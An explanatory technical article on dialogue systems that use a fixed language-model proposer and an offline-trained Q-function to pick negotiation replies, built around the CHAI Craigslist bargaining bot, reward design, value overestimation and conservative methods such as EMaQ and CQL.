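# Dialogue systems that choose among language-model replies with a Q-function learned offline

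## How a dialogue system picks a reply with a Q-function

A dialogue system can separate writing replies from choosing among them. In the systems described here, a fixed language model, the proposer, generates several possible replies at each turn. A second component, the Q-function or critic, scores each candidate by estimating how well the whole conversation will turn out if the system sends that reply now. The Q-function learns only from recorded conversations, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. Most of the systems date from 2017 to 2023 and use language models that are small by present standards. Some negotiate prices. Others, including MILABOT and a Google Assistant bot, hold open-ended conversations, and their candidates do not always come from a single language model.

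The bot in *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) plays the seller of items advertised on Craigslist, a site for classified ads. At each turn, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had already tuned on bargaining dialogues, writes five replies with a blank wherever a price belongs. The system draws five prices, pairs every reply with every price, and passes the 25 combinations to the Q-function, which scores each one. It then picks one at random to send, with higher-scoring combinations more likely to be picked. In one conversation, the bot had a duplex to let at $3,395, and a human buyer who had just learnt that the price excluded utilities asked whether it could do $3,000. The bot answered that it could not go that low and asked for $3,300, and the buyer agreed. In a similar exchange over the same duplex, GPT-2 without a Q-function responded to the request for $3,000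 by offering $2,200. Verma and colleagues chose these transcripts for the paper, so they illustrate the mechanism but prove little about how often it works.

### A conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with acting for long-run reward, treats such a task as a Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions, and they carry over to conversation without much strain. The state s is everything the system has to go on when its turn comes: the dialogue so far and, in a sale, the advertisement. The action a is the reply it sends. The other person then answers, which produces the next state s′. Since the same reply can draw different answers, the theory attaches a probability to each possible s′. The reward r(s, a) is a number for how good the step was, and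 a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return of a conversation is the sum of its rewards, with each later one shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A deal ten turns away counts almost as much as a deal now if the discount factor γ is close to 1, but nothing after the present reply counts if γ is 0.

The Markov assumption is that the present state contains everything from the past that affects what comes next. Conversations satisfy it only roughly. In the Craigslist task, the buyer has a private target price that the seller never sees, which makes the problem partially observed, as Levine and colleagues define the term. Researchers usually put the whole dialogue history into the state and hope that it reveals enough of the hidden information.

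Q(s, a) is the return that the system can expect if it sends reply a in state s and follows its policy from then on. When the policy is the best possible one, Q obeys the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

E is the average over next states, and max is the highest value among all the replies a′ available to the system in each next state. A reply's value is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best reply available after the other person has answered.

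Verma and colleagues set the reward for a deal at ten times the agreed price divided by the list price, and the reward for a conversation that ends in a rejection at −20. In the duplex example, agreeing to $3,000 gives an immediate reward of 8.84 if it closes the deal. A counter-offer of $3,300 gives no immediate reward, so its value depends on what follows. The probabilities and the γ of 0.95 used here are invented. If seven buyers in ten accept the counter-offer, for a reward of 9.72, and the other three repeat their $3,000 offer, which the seller can then accept for 8.84, the counter-offer is worth 0.95 × (0.7 × 9.72 + 0.3 × 8.84), or 8.98, slightly more than agreeing. If one of those three buyers breaks off instead, for a reward of −20, the counter-offer is worth only 6.24, and agreeing is the better choice.

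A neural network learns Q without being given these probabilities or estimating them. It trains on recorded steps, each consisting of a state, the reply somebody sent, the reward and the next state. For each step, the training program computes the right-hand side of the equation using the network's current estimates, then adjusts the network so that its value for the recorded reply moves toward that target. Computing targets partly from the network's own estimates is called bootstrapping. In a sales conversation the reward comes at the end, and repeated passes over the data spread its effect to the values of earlier turns.

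### Why the learning is offline, and why that is hard

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error. For a dialogue system, the trials would be conversations with people, and Levine and colleagues think that holding enough of them for training may cost too much. Users can also teach a bot harmful behaviour if it learns during live conversations. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020) avoids this risk by collecting the conversations first and training the bot afterwards.

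A program could play the human side of the conversation. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) argues that a realistic one may be out of reach for rich dialogue, and a system trained with a poor one learns the wrong behavior. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a bargaining bot against a simulated partner that tended to give in after a few rounds of insistence, so the bot learned to insist. This annoyed human partners, and the bot reached agreement in 22% of its conversations with them, compared with 84% for the version that had only imitated human negotiators. Simulated partners have improved since then. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and live results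 for 43 pairs of chatbot strategies. When both results showed a significant change, the direction matched 86% of the time. The researchers still use simulation only to screen strategies, and confirm the results on real users.

A dialogue system can learn from recorded conversations instead of trials. These recordings often exist already, since a business can log the conversations its human staff have. In *Grounded in Reality* (2025), an agent learns from a fixed set of expert-led conversations what to ask next and when to stop.

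The difficulty comes from the max in the Bellman equation, which ranges over every reply the system could send next. A recorded dialogue shows only what happened after the reply someone sent, and most possible replies were never sent. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ strings of ten words. He and colleagues count 6,682 dialogues in the Craigslist data, with an average of 9.2 turns each, or about 61,000 turns in total. The network has to extrapolate for all other strings. Some of its estimates are too high and others too low, and the max selects those that are too high. An out-of-distribution reply, one unlike those in the training data, can therefore get a very high value that the data don't support.

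The inflated value then enters the target for the preceding turn, and a later pass carries it to the turn before that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an overestimate distorts other estimates in this way. With live trials, the system would tend to correct the error, because it would try the overrated reply, get a poor result and lower the value. Levine and colleagues point out that a system limited to a fixed record never makes that trial, so the errors can accumulate with every round of training.

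In an experiment outside dialogue, reported in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), a standard algorithm learned to control a simulated running robot from recordings of expert control. Its Q-values were enormous and positive while its actual returns were negative, and adding more recordings did not fix the discrepancy. This is probably because experts seldom take the bad actions whose values the network needs to get right. Having few recordings still makes the errors worse. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) notes that more actions then go unseen and that neural networks extrapolate less reliably. This matters for dialogue systems because dialogues with known outcomes are scarce. *SMAC* (2026) still names errors in value estimation as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome. The remedies it lists either keep the system to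 actions near the data or deliberately lower the values of actions outside it.

A proposer is a remedy of the first kind. When the max runs over only a handful of candidates from a language model, as in one of CHAI's training methods, high-scoring gibberish is rarely among them. *EMaQ* (2020) gives the general theory in terms of N, the number of sampled actions. At N = 1, the Q-function learns the value of continuing as the people in the data did, and as N grows, the procedure approaches full Q-learning. The protection is only partial, because a fluent reply that no seller in the data ever sent may still be out of distribution, where the Q-function's estimates are unreliable.

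### Fluency from one source, the goal from another

Two older approaches help explain why the work is split this way. From the 1990s on, designers of task-oriented systems used reinforcement learning to choose among hand-made dialogue acts, such as "greet" or "propose a price", and filled in the words from templates. This kept the choice manageable but restricted the language. Others later applied reinforcement learning to the word-by-word generator itself, and the language often deteriorated. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) found that two bots drifted away from human language when both kept learning from negotiating with each other. In the Craigslist tests by He and colleagues, the three most common sentences of each word-level bot made up between 81.6% and 100% of everything it sent.

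A fixed proposer cannot drift like that, because the reward never changes its weights. GPT-2 learned to write from unlabelled text, which Verma and colleagues estimate is many orders of magnitude larger than the annotated dialogue datasets. Because GPT-2 can already write English, the Q-function only has to learn from a few thousand bargaining sessions which of several passable replies tends to lead to a good sale.

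The language model is poorly suited to making that choice because it is trained to imitate. It ranks replies by how probable they are as a continuation of the text, and the most probable reply is often a bad move. For example, Lewis and colleagues point out that a model that can accept an offer or make a counter-offer will often give acceptance the higher probability, because there are fewer ways to agree than to propose something else. Their imitation-trained bots wrote fluently but gave in too easily.

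The Q-function can only choose among the replies that the language model generates. If all five are bad, the system sends a bad reply, no matter how accurate the scores are.

### How a Q-function differs from a reward model

A Q-function estimates what will happen if the system sends a given reply. It can be mistaken for the reward model used in training chatbots, because both take a dialogue and a reply as input and output a number. But in the dominant form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, the reward model scores a single response rather than estimating what will follow from it.

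When γ is set to 0, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation reduces to r(s, a), so the scorer learns only the immediate reward. This one-step scorer is also called a bandit. In the duplex example, it would rate the $3,000 deal at 8.84 and the counter-offer at 0, and it would take the first offer from every buyer. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026), which deals with assigning each turn of a dialogue to one of several language models, states that considering only the immediate reward loses nothing provided that what the user writes next does not depend on the dialogue so far. Hardly any real negotiation meets that condition.

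The component's name doesn't reliably show whether it accounts for later turns, though. A human rater may well consider the next few turns when judging a reply, and some rewards are designed to include them. *CollabLLM* (2025) rates a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and scoring the whole conversation. Lewis and colleagues used much the same calculation in 2017 to pick replies in a game of dividing up objects. Their bot generated ten candidates, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the candidate with the best average result. Its mean score against people rose from 4.7 to 5.2 points out of 10. A Q-function estimates the same kind of quantity, but the heavy computation happens during training, so choosing a reply takes one evaluation per candidate and no simulation.

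Choosing replies by a distant outcome is difficult because that outcome may hardly depend on any one reply. Zhu and colleagues encountered this problem with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. Their value model predicts 39 user behaviours, including gaining an insight, abandoning the session and returning days later. The system scores each candidate reply with a weighted sum of these predictions for the dialogue with that reply added. When the score used only the prediction of whether the user would return, the candidates scored almost the same. The median advantage of the selected reply was 0.010, compared with 0.140 for a mixture that included shorter-term signals. The model learns from behaviour that users actually showed, with no Bellman target, so its training never takes a max over unseen replies. The system does take a max when it selects the highest-scored candidate, so it can still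 choose a reply because the model overestimated it.

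## Turning recorded conversations into states, actions and rewards

To train a Q-function on recorded conversations, researchers must first divide each conversation into steps, choose the network's input at each step, and assign a number to the outcome. CHAI is a convenient example because its task is negotiating a price and because Verma and colleagues tried five different rewards.

### The CraigslistBargain recordings

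He and colleagues took 1,402 postings for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics from the San Francisco Bay Area pages of Craigslist. They made three scenarios from each posting by giving the buyer a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of the list price. Pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, played buyer and seller. The dataset contains 6,682 conversations, a figure Verma and colleagues mistakenly give as the number of advertisements. Since the postings yield only 4,206 scenarios, many pairs must have been given the same scenario as another pair.

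Both workers saw the list price, the description and any photos. They chatted freely, and the researchers encouraged them to praise the item and to bargain over extras such as delivery. Either worker could quit or make a formal offer at any time, and the other could accept or reject the offer. CHAI's four response types are message, offer, accept and reject. They don't include quitting, so anyone reusing the recordings has to decide what reward to give a conversation that ended because a worker quit.

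The recorded outcomes contain errors. In *Exploring Early Prediction of Buyer-Seller Negotiation Outcomes*, Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2020) tried to predict the final price from the early part of each conversation. About 75% of the conversations had ended in agreement, but in some of these the recorded price was not the one the two workers had negotiated, and in others the workers saw different products. Before making predictions, the researchers removed the conversations without a deal, nearly all deals outside 30% to 200% of the list price, and chats about the task itself, which left 4,935 conversations. A few wrong prices do little harm to a language model learning to write, but they give a Q-function wrong rewards, because its reward is the final price.

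Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CraigslistBargains* lists 5,247 conversations for training, 597 for validation and 838 for testing. It also describes rule-generated labels for the intent and price of each turn. The test conversations lack these labels.

### From transcript to training steps

CHAI plays the seller, so each step begins just after the buyer speaks. The state consists of the buyer's utterance, the text of the listing, a price expressed as a fraction of the list price, and the response type. An action consists of an utterance, a price and a type. CHAI also has to give the network the earlier turns, so it uses GPT-2 to convert the listing and the whole dialogue so far into a vector.

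Chawla and colleagues print a conversation between two workers about a bike with a list price of $300. Under CHAI's scheme, it becomes five training steps:

| What the buyer has just said | Seller's reply | Buyer's price | Seller's price | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how long the seller has had the bike | A little over a month | none | none | 0 |
| Asks whether anything is wrong with it | Nothing | none | none | 0 |
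| Offers $150 | Refuses, asks for $225 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Offers $200 | Agrees to $200 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Confirms | Enters a formal offer of $200, which the buyer accepts | none | 0.67 | 6.67 |

Only the formal offer earns a reward, although the refusal at $150 may have been the reply that mattered most.

CHAI replaces each price in the text with a placeholder and represents the price separately as a fraction of the list price. This lets the Q-function compare prices as quantities, whereas a language model handles $3,300 as a string of symbols that doesn't show it is close to $3,295.

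Dividing by the list price makes prices for a cheap phone and an expensive car comparable. When Chawla and colleagues predicted the same average dollar price for every item, 3.9% of their predictions came within 10% of the agreed price, compared with 56.7% when they predicted the average fraction of the list price. But the division also means that giving up a tenth of the list price lowers the bot's reward by one point whether the item is a $10 pair of batteries or a duplex at $3,395 a month.

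A program must tell prices from other numbers, such as the 16 in "16 GB", to put a blank in the right place. The rule that He and colleagues used for their own bot counts any number with a dollar sign as a price. A number without one counts only if its neighbouring words also appear next to known prices in the training data and it is at most 1.5 times the list price.

The scheme loses some information. An action holds a single price, but the bike seller refused $150 and asked for $225 in one message. The state also holds a single price. If the dialogue history enters GPT-2 with its placeholders, as the paper's description suggests, the Q-function's input does not include what either side offered three turns earlier.

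Instead of using placeholders, Chawla and colleagues left prices in the text but rewrote them in thousandths of the list price, so that $200 for the bike became 667. When they tested BERT, a language model of about the same age as GPT-2, it recovered the agreed price from such a number to within 10% in more than nine cases out of ten. Newer models can choose the figures themselves. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026), the seller writes two or three sentences followed by a structured record of the terms it proposes, and a program computes the reward from those terms. These sellers train by negotiating with other language models rather than from recordings.

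### What a refusal costs

Suppose the buyer offers 60% of the list price. Under CHAI's reward, accepting earns ten times that fraction, or 6. The bot could instead make a final offer at 80%, which earns 8 if the buyer accepts and −20 if the buyer refuses. With p for the chance of acceptance, the final offer is the better choice when

8p − 20(1 − p) > 6

or p > 26/28, about 93%. Without the penalty, the condition is 8p > 6, and a 75% chance is enough. In general, if accepting now earns a, the counter-offer would earn b, and a refusal costs L, the bot should take the risk only when p exceeds (a + L)/(b + L). Doubling the penalty to 40 raises the threshold to 96%.

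The example assumes that a refusal ends the conversation. If it doesn't, asking for more is much safer. The example also ignores discounting, which has a small effect here. With a discount factor of 0.95 for the extra turn, the threshold is 94%.

Any sale, even at 1% of the list price, beats a rejection under this reward. He and colleagues had used a different scale for their bargaining bot. Its seller earned 1 at the list price, 0 halfway between the list price and the buyer's target, and −1 if there was no agreement. A sale at the buyer's target therefore earns −1, the same as no sale. With a target of 50%, the offer at 60% is worth −0.6 and the counter-offer at 80% is worth 0.2, so countering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of acceptance exceeds one third. He and colleagues attribute their bot's refusal to compromise to its simulated partner, but the reward also encouraged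 it.

Recent work is divided on whether a seller should ever prefer no deal to a bad one. Tabacof and Joglekar give each deal a reward from 0 to 1 based on its value to the seller, and give −0.3 for ending without a deal, so even the worst deal is better than none. With these rewards, a seller should risk losing a deal worth 0.6 to try for one worth 0.8 only if it has at least an 82% chance of getting the better deal.

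*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) instead defines the reward as the seller's share of the margin between cost and list price, with −1 for breaking the seller's instructions, which include a ban on selling below cost. *Learning to Sell* (2026) uses a similar reward and explains that a seller can avoid the penalty by walking away from a buyer who values the item at less than its cost.

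CraigslistBargain doesn't record what the item is worth to the seller, so *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) had to infer the lowest acceptable price. It used 70% of the list price, following He and colleagues. By that convention, the seller in the example should turn down 60% even if no better offer is coming, but under CHAI's reward the seller should accept it unless the buyer is almost certain to pay more.

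### Five rewards compared

Verma and colleagues trained CHAI with five different rewards and ran each version through 50 negotiations with a rule-based buyer from He and colleagues. Prices and revenue are fractions of the list price, and a failed negotiation counts as zero revenue.

| Reward | Deals closed | Average price offered | Average price accepted | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 for a deal, −20 for a rejection, whatever the price | 74% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
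| Closeness to the midpoint of the two sides' targets | 76% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Price, with a penalty larger than 20 | 90% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Price only | 34% | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Price, with a penalty of 20 (the version used in CHAI) | 66% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

Two of the accepted prices look swapped. Revenue should equal the share of deals closed times the average accepted price, and in the first three rows it does, to within rounding. The price-only agent's reported revenue is 0.29, but its listed price gives 0.34 × 0.76 = 0.26, while the last row's price gives 0.34 × 0.87 = 0.30. The last row's reported revenue is 0.51, but its listed price gives 0.66 × 0.87 = 0.57, while the price-only agent's price gives 0.66 × 0.76 = 0.50. The standard deviations in the paper also fit better if the two prices are exchanged.

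The price-only agent earned the least, and its risk-taking doesn't fully explain why. Its reward is revenue times ten, so if its value estimates had been correct and it had acted on them, no other version should have earned more. Its Q-function most likely overestimated how readily buyers accept high prices.

In the earlier example, suppose the true chance that the buyer accepts 80% of the list price is 70%, but the Q-function's values imply 85%. The price-only agent makes the offer because 85% is above its threshold of 75%. Its estimated average reward is 6.8, but the actual average is 5.6, less than the 6 it turned down. With the penalty of 20, the threshold is 93%, so the agent takes the 6. The penalty leaves a margin for error in the estimates, which is probably necessary for a Q-function trained on a few thousand conversations.

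The prices offered support this reading. Verma and colleagues report an average of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.29 for the price-only agent. These figures are possible only if some offers were above the list price. According to He and colleagues, their rule-based agent rejects any offer worse than its bottom line, which for a buyer is the list price.

There is a second possible explanation. CHAI picks a reply at random, with odds that depend on the gaps between the Q-values. A large penalty tends to widen the gaps between safe and risky replies, so the bot picks the safe ones more consistently. Changing the reward thus changed both how the bot ranked replies and how consistently it picked the higher-ranked ones, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

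Fifty negotiations are enough to establish the largest differences. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the closing rate is about 22% to 48% for the price-only agent and 79% to 96% for the agent with the larger penalty. These two agents' revenues differ by 0.39, with a standard error of 0.07. But fifty negotiations are too few to distinguish the revenue of the version used in CHAI, 0.51, from that of the agent that ignored price, 0.55.

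The effect of chance in training is harder to assess, because Verma and colleagues don't say how many times they trained each version. They also don't give the size of the larger penalty or the training method they used for these agents. One result suggests that chance matters, since the agent rewarded only for closing deals closed fewer of them than the agent with the larger penalty. In a separate test with 200 negotiations per method against the same kind of buyer, CHAI's three training methods closed between 61.5% and 74% of sales, with revenue of 0.48 to 0.52. The last row is therefore probably about right, but the other four rows have no similar check.

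Results with a single rule-based buyer are also weak evidence of how a seller would do with people, and more negotiations with that buyer would not make the evidence stronger. Tabacof and Joglekar ran 1,152 negotiations per seller, split between two buyers that the sellers had not faced in training. For one of their small sellers, the gain from training came mainly against the buyer from the same model family as the training buyers. They trained each seller only once, and warn that their intervals therefore leave out the variation between training runs.

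Verma and colleagues say they chose their reward to balance closing deals against revenue. In their test, the larger penalty did better on both. If the two accepted prices are indeed swapped, it also did no worse on price per sale (0.77 against 0.76). The results support penalizing rejections, but they give no reason to choose 20 over a larger penalty.

### Outcomes, ratings and reactions

A final price is about the easiest reward to obtain, because the negotiation itself produces it. Rating every reply takes far more work. Sellers wrote roughly half of the 61,000 turns in CraigslistBargain, so rating each of their turns once would take about 30,000 judgements. A classifier that scores the user's reaction, for example the sentiment of the next message, requires an intermediate amount of work, because people label some examples once and the classifier can then score any number of recorded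 turns.

Using the agreed price as the reward saves money, but it is a less precise measure of individual replies. The same refusal may come before a sale at half the list price or at nine tenths of it, depending on the buyer's private target. Chawla and colleagues' best feature-based model was given that target, yet its predictions from the first fifth of a conversation came within 10% of the agreed price only 67% of the time. That figure rose to 89% with four fifths of the conversation, when the two sides have usually named their prices. The outcome is therefore a very noisy signal for early replies.

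A rating applies to a single reply, which avoids that problem, and it suits open conversation, where there is no sale price to record. Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, used crowd-sourced data for their Google Assistant bot. But raters disagree, and they may judge how good a reply looks rather than what it leads to. Tabacof and Joglekar avoid rewards for single turns in bargaining for a related reason. Such rewards need a judge or a rule about concessions, and either would build in a strategy that the seller was supposed to discover. For instance, a rater who dislikes hard bargaining would teach the bot to concede.

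In a negotiation, a reaction classifier could be even worse. Buyers are pleased when the price falls, so rewarding their pleasure would teach the seller to give in. The classifier also misses people who leave without replying. If it consistently misreads polite phrases as delight, a bot that maximizes its score will learn to elicit those phrases.

A reward based only on the final price also ignores other parts of a negotiation. In an example from He and colleagues, a seller agrees to accept $225 for a television listed at $275 and to deliver it. CHAI's reward for that sale would be 8.18 with or without the delivery. False statements about an item's condition wouldn't lower the reward either, as long as the buyer accepts. A designer can add terms to the reward, as Tabacof and Joglekar do with deductions of at most 0.05 each for malformed turns and for dragging out the negotiation. The designer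 must then choose a weight for each term, deciding, for example, how much honesty should count relative to the sale price.

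## Proposing candidates and training the Q-function

Verma and colleagues tuned GPT-2 on the bargaining dialogues, fixed its weights, and only then trained CHAI's Q-function, a much smaller network.

### Preparing the candidates

The researchers tuned GPT-2 on a transcript of each scenario, which gave the listing's title and description, then the dialogue with each price replaced by a placeholder. They turned formal moves into plain words, so a seller's acceptance became "accept". GPT-2 could then propose moves as well as sentences, and a program could identify the response type by checking for the words "offer", "accept" and "reject". The researchers tuned two sizes of GPT-2 and kept the larger one, GPT-2-medium, based on their hand ratings of sample output rather than how well the finished bot sold.

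Training the Q-function requires candidate replies for the turn after each recorded step. Each step is used many times, and generating new replies each time would be slow, so Verma and colleagues generated five per step in advance and drew from those. The recordings contain roughly 30,000 seller turns, which required about 150,000 replies. Because the five replies for a step never change, one that the Q-function overrates can distort the training target every time the step is used. New samples would include such a reply only occasionally.

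The program draws each price uniformly between 70% and 100% of the previous offer, roughly the range that sellers in the data used. Verma and colleagues don't specify whose offer they mean, but most of their transcripts fit the seller's own last price. In the duplex conversation, for example, CHAI's $3,300 was 97% of the list price and 110% of the offer the buyer had just made.

This rule determines much of the bargaining before the Q-function scores any candidates. It never raises the price. A single draw averages 85% of the previous offer, and the highest of five draws averages 95%. Even if the Q-function always chose the highest price, the bot's price would fall by about 5% with each offer, or about 14% after three offers.

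### The network and its inputs

To score a candidate, CHAI runs the listing and dialogue through GPT-2 twice, first without the candidate and then with it added at the end. Each time, it averages GPT-2's features for all the tokens (word pieces) into one vector. The first vector represents the state and the second the action. The Q-function takes both vectors as input, along with the price and response type of the buyer's last turn and of the candidate. It is a feed-forward network with two layers of 256 units, and it outputs a single number. If each vector has 1,024 entries, as is standard for GPT-2-medium, the network has about 600,000 weights, compared with about 350 million in GPT-2-medium.

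Averaging makes a candidate's wording hard to detect. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so adding a reply at the end doesn't change the features of the earlier tokens. If the listing and history take up 190 tokens and the candidate 10, then 95% of the tokens in the second average are the same for every candidate, and this share grows as the conversation gets longer. The price is a separate input, so averaging doesn't dilute it. The network can learn to amplify small differences in wording, but with a few thousand conversations it probably learns more from prices than from words. Verma and colleagues did not test whether it does.

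### The proposal-sampled target

In its simplest version, CHAI-prop, the Q-function learns from a target that takes the best value among N sampled candidates:

target = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a₁, …, a_N of Q̄(s′, aᵢ) ]

The proposer supplies the candidates a₁ to a_N. Q̄ is the target network, a second copy of the network being trained. After each update, its weights move 5% of the way toward those of the trained network, which keeps the targets from shifting abruptly. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target.

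Suppose a recorded seller refused an offer, the buyer replied, and the target network scores five candidates for the seller's next turn at 5.1, 6.3, 4.0, 7.2 and 6.9. The refusal earned no immediate reward, so with a discount factor of 0.95 (Verma and colleagues don't give theirs), its target is 0.95 times the highest score, 7.2, or 6.84. If the network currently values the refusal at 6.0, the update raises that value slightly. This target doesn't depend on what the recorded seller said next. The last step of a conversation has no next turn, so its target is the reward alone, such as the 6.67 for the bike.

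Suppose the max also covered a nonsense string that the network wrongly scores at 15. The target would be 0.95 × 15, or 14.25, and training would raise the value of an ordinary refusal toward it. Later passes could carry the error to the preceding turn as a target of up to 13.54, and to the turn before that as 12.86. None of these values is possible if buyers pay at most the list price, because a sale at that price earns 10. A cap on the targets would therefore catch this error, but it would miss a reply worth 5 that the network scores at 9, and a fluent proposer is more likely to produce such a reply than gibberish.

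### How the number of candidates limits the policy

The target applies the expected-max operator from *EMaQ*. An earlier algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning, sampled actions from a model of the recorded behaviour and then used a second network to shift each action slightly toward a higher value. *EMaQ* drops the second network and relies on drawing enough samples. This suits dialogue because a sentence, unlike a motor command, can't be shifted by a small amount.

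The number of candidates, N, limits how far the bot's replies can differ from what the proposer usually generates. The bot draws N replies and sends the one with the highest score, so its chance of sending a particular reply is at most N times the chance that the proposer generates it in one draw. With N = 5, a reply that the proposer generates once in a thousand draws can be sent at most once in 200 turns on average, however high its score.

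A small calculation for two hypothetical cases shows why the choice of N matters. In the first, the proposer generates only the five replies above, each equally often, and the same reply can be drawn more than once. In the second, 1% of its output is the nonsense string with a score of 15.

| Draws (N) | Average target, five sensible replies only | Chance that the draws include the nonsense | Average target with the nonsense |
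|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.61 | 1% | 5.69 |
| 5 | 6.69 | 5% | 7.06 |
| 25 | 6.84 | 22% | 8.49 |
| 100 | 6.84 | 63% | 11.54 |
| 400 | 6.84 | 98% | 14.12 |

Increasing the number of draws from 5 to 400 raises the target by 0.15 when every reply is sensible, and by about 7 when one reply in a hundred is not sensible. The table covers a single update, and bootstrapping would compound the difference over further updates.

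*EMaQ* proves that a larger N never makes the policy worse if the Q-values are exact. It also proves that the values for a given N fall below the best achievable with replies the proposer can generate by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest gap, over all states, between the value of the best reply and the average value of the best of N sampled replies. For N = 5 in the example, the gap is 0.16 and γ/(1 − γ) is 19, so the bound is 3.0. This bound covers conversations of unlimited length, and the same reasoning gives about 0.6 for a seller with five turns.

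The experiments in *EMaQ* used simulated robots and values of N from 5 to 400. Five samples clearly improved on imitation in almost all the standard locomotion tests. In one of them, choosing the best of five random movements at each step raised the return from 0 to 2,000. Larger values of N helped on some datasets and hurt on others, which the paper attributes to remaining errors in the value estimates. On a second group of tasks, the best N ranged from 8 to 128.

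The choice of proposer also mattered. When the researchers replaced their model of the recorded behaviour with an older type, the replacement imitated the data about equally well on its own but gave much worse results with the Q-function. Reading samples of a proposer's output, as Verma and colleagues did, may therefore miss faults that matter once a Q-function selects the highest-scored candidates.

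The operator's values are exactly correct for a bot that draws N replies and always sends the highest-scored one. CHAI only favours higher-scored replies, so its Q-function gives the values for a somewhat better negotiator than the one that runs.

### A penalty on replies outside the data

To keep the Q-function from overrating fluent replies that no recorded seller sent, CHAI-CQL adds a conservative penalty to the training loss:

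loss = (Q(s, a) − target)² + α · [ log Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In the bracket, a is the recorded reply and a′ ranges over all possible replies. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when some reply scores far above the recorded one. The weight α sets the importance of the penalty relative to fitting the target.

If the recorded reply scores 6.0 and the alternatives are the five candidates from before, the logarithm is 8.16 and the penalty is 2.16. Adding the nonsense string, which scores 15, raises the penalty to 9.0. Training then lowers each reply's score in proportion to its share of the summed exponentials, which is 99.9% for the nonsense, while the last term raises the recorded reply's score. Without the nonsense, the candidate at 7.2 has a share of 38% and the one at 4.0 has less than 2%. Training therefore lowers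 the highest scores most, and these are the most likely to distort a target.

Summing over every possible string is infeasible, so in practice the penalty must use sampled replies. The penalty does not affect strings that the proposer never generates, but those strings never enter the target either.

The penalty lowers the estimates for overrated replies, but it also lowers them for replies that really are better than what the recorded seller said, and the recordings contain nothing at that state to raise those estimates again. A large α therefore makes the bot behave more like the people in the data. The original paper, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), aims for estimates that are a lower bound on the true values. Such a bound guards against choosing replies that turn out worse than estimated, but it can rank replies badly if it is much looser for some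 than for others.

For the Google Assistant bot, Cohen and colleagues used a closely related penalty. It is the average Q-value of replies chosen by the new policy minus the average Q-value of replies chosen as in the recordings, so it shrinks as the two ways of choosing become more alike. They added it because the bot had rarely taken some actions, which makes the values of those actions very noisy. They set α to 0.1 in most versions, started from a network already trained without the penalty, and found that tuning α mattered much less than tuning the learning rate.

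Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce the excess pessimism. Their targets use the rewards recorded over several later steps instead of one reward plus an estimate, which keeps the values closer to what the recorded behaviour earned. They report better results than one-step methods on D4RL, a standard set of mostly robotic tasks. They did not test dialogue, but the method looks well suited to bargaining, where the end of the conversation is seldom more than a few turns away. In the bike conversation, the refusal at $150 came two steps before a reward of 6.67, so its value can be calculated from the recording as 0.95² × 6.67, or 6.02, without an estimate.

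### A price proposer held near the data

CHAI-BRAC changes how the bot proposes prices. The name refers to behaviour-regularised actor-critic, a family of methods that penalise a policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. Here the policy in question is a small network that replaces the uniform draw between 70% and 100%. Given the conversation, it outputs a bell curve over prices, and training maximises

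E[ Q(s, a′) ] − KL( π(· | s), π_B(· | s) )

The first term is the average Q-value of replies that combine the network's prices with GPT-2's texts. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's bell curve π differs from π_B, a bell curve fitted to the recorded prices. The mean and spread of π_B depend linearly on the previous offer.

To see how strong the constraint is, suppose recorded sellers in some situation ask for 90% of the list price on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the Q-value rises by 1 for every 10 points added to the price. If the spread stays the same, raising the mean by d incurs a penalty of d²/(2 × 0.05²) and raises the Q-value by 10d. The best choice is d = 0.025, so the bot asks for 92.5% on average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would ask for 100%. The network can therefore move further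 from the data where recorded sellers varied more, which is also where the Q-function was trained on a wider range of prices.

The target also changes, because it no longer contains a max:

target = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q̄(s′, a′) ]

If the five candidates from the earlier example are typical of what GPT-2 and the price network produce, their average of 5.9 gives a target of 5.61, whereas CHAI-prop would use 6.84. Values learned from such averages describe a bot that chooses its prices well but uses whatever wording GPT-2 produces. The deployed bot also selects among texts, so these values understate what it can earn later in a conversation and make closing the deal now look better than it is.

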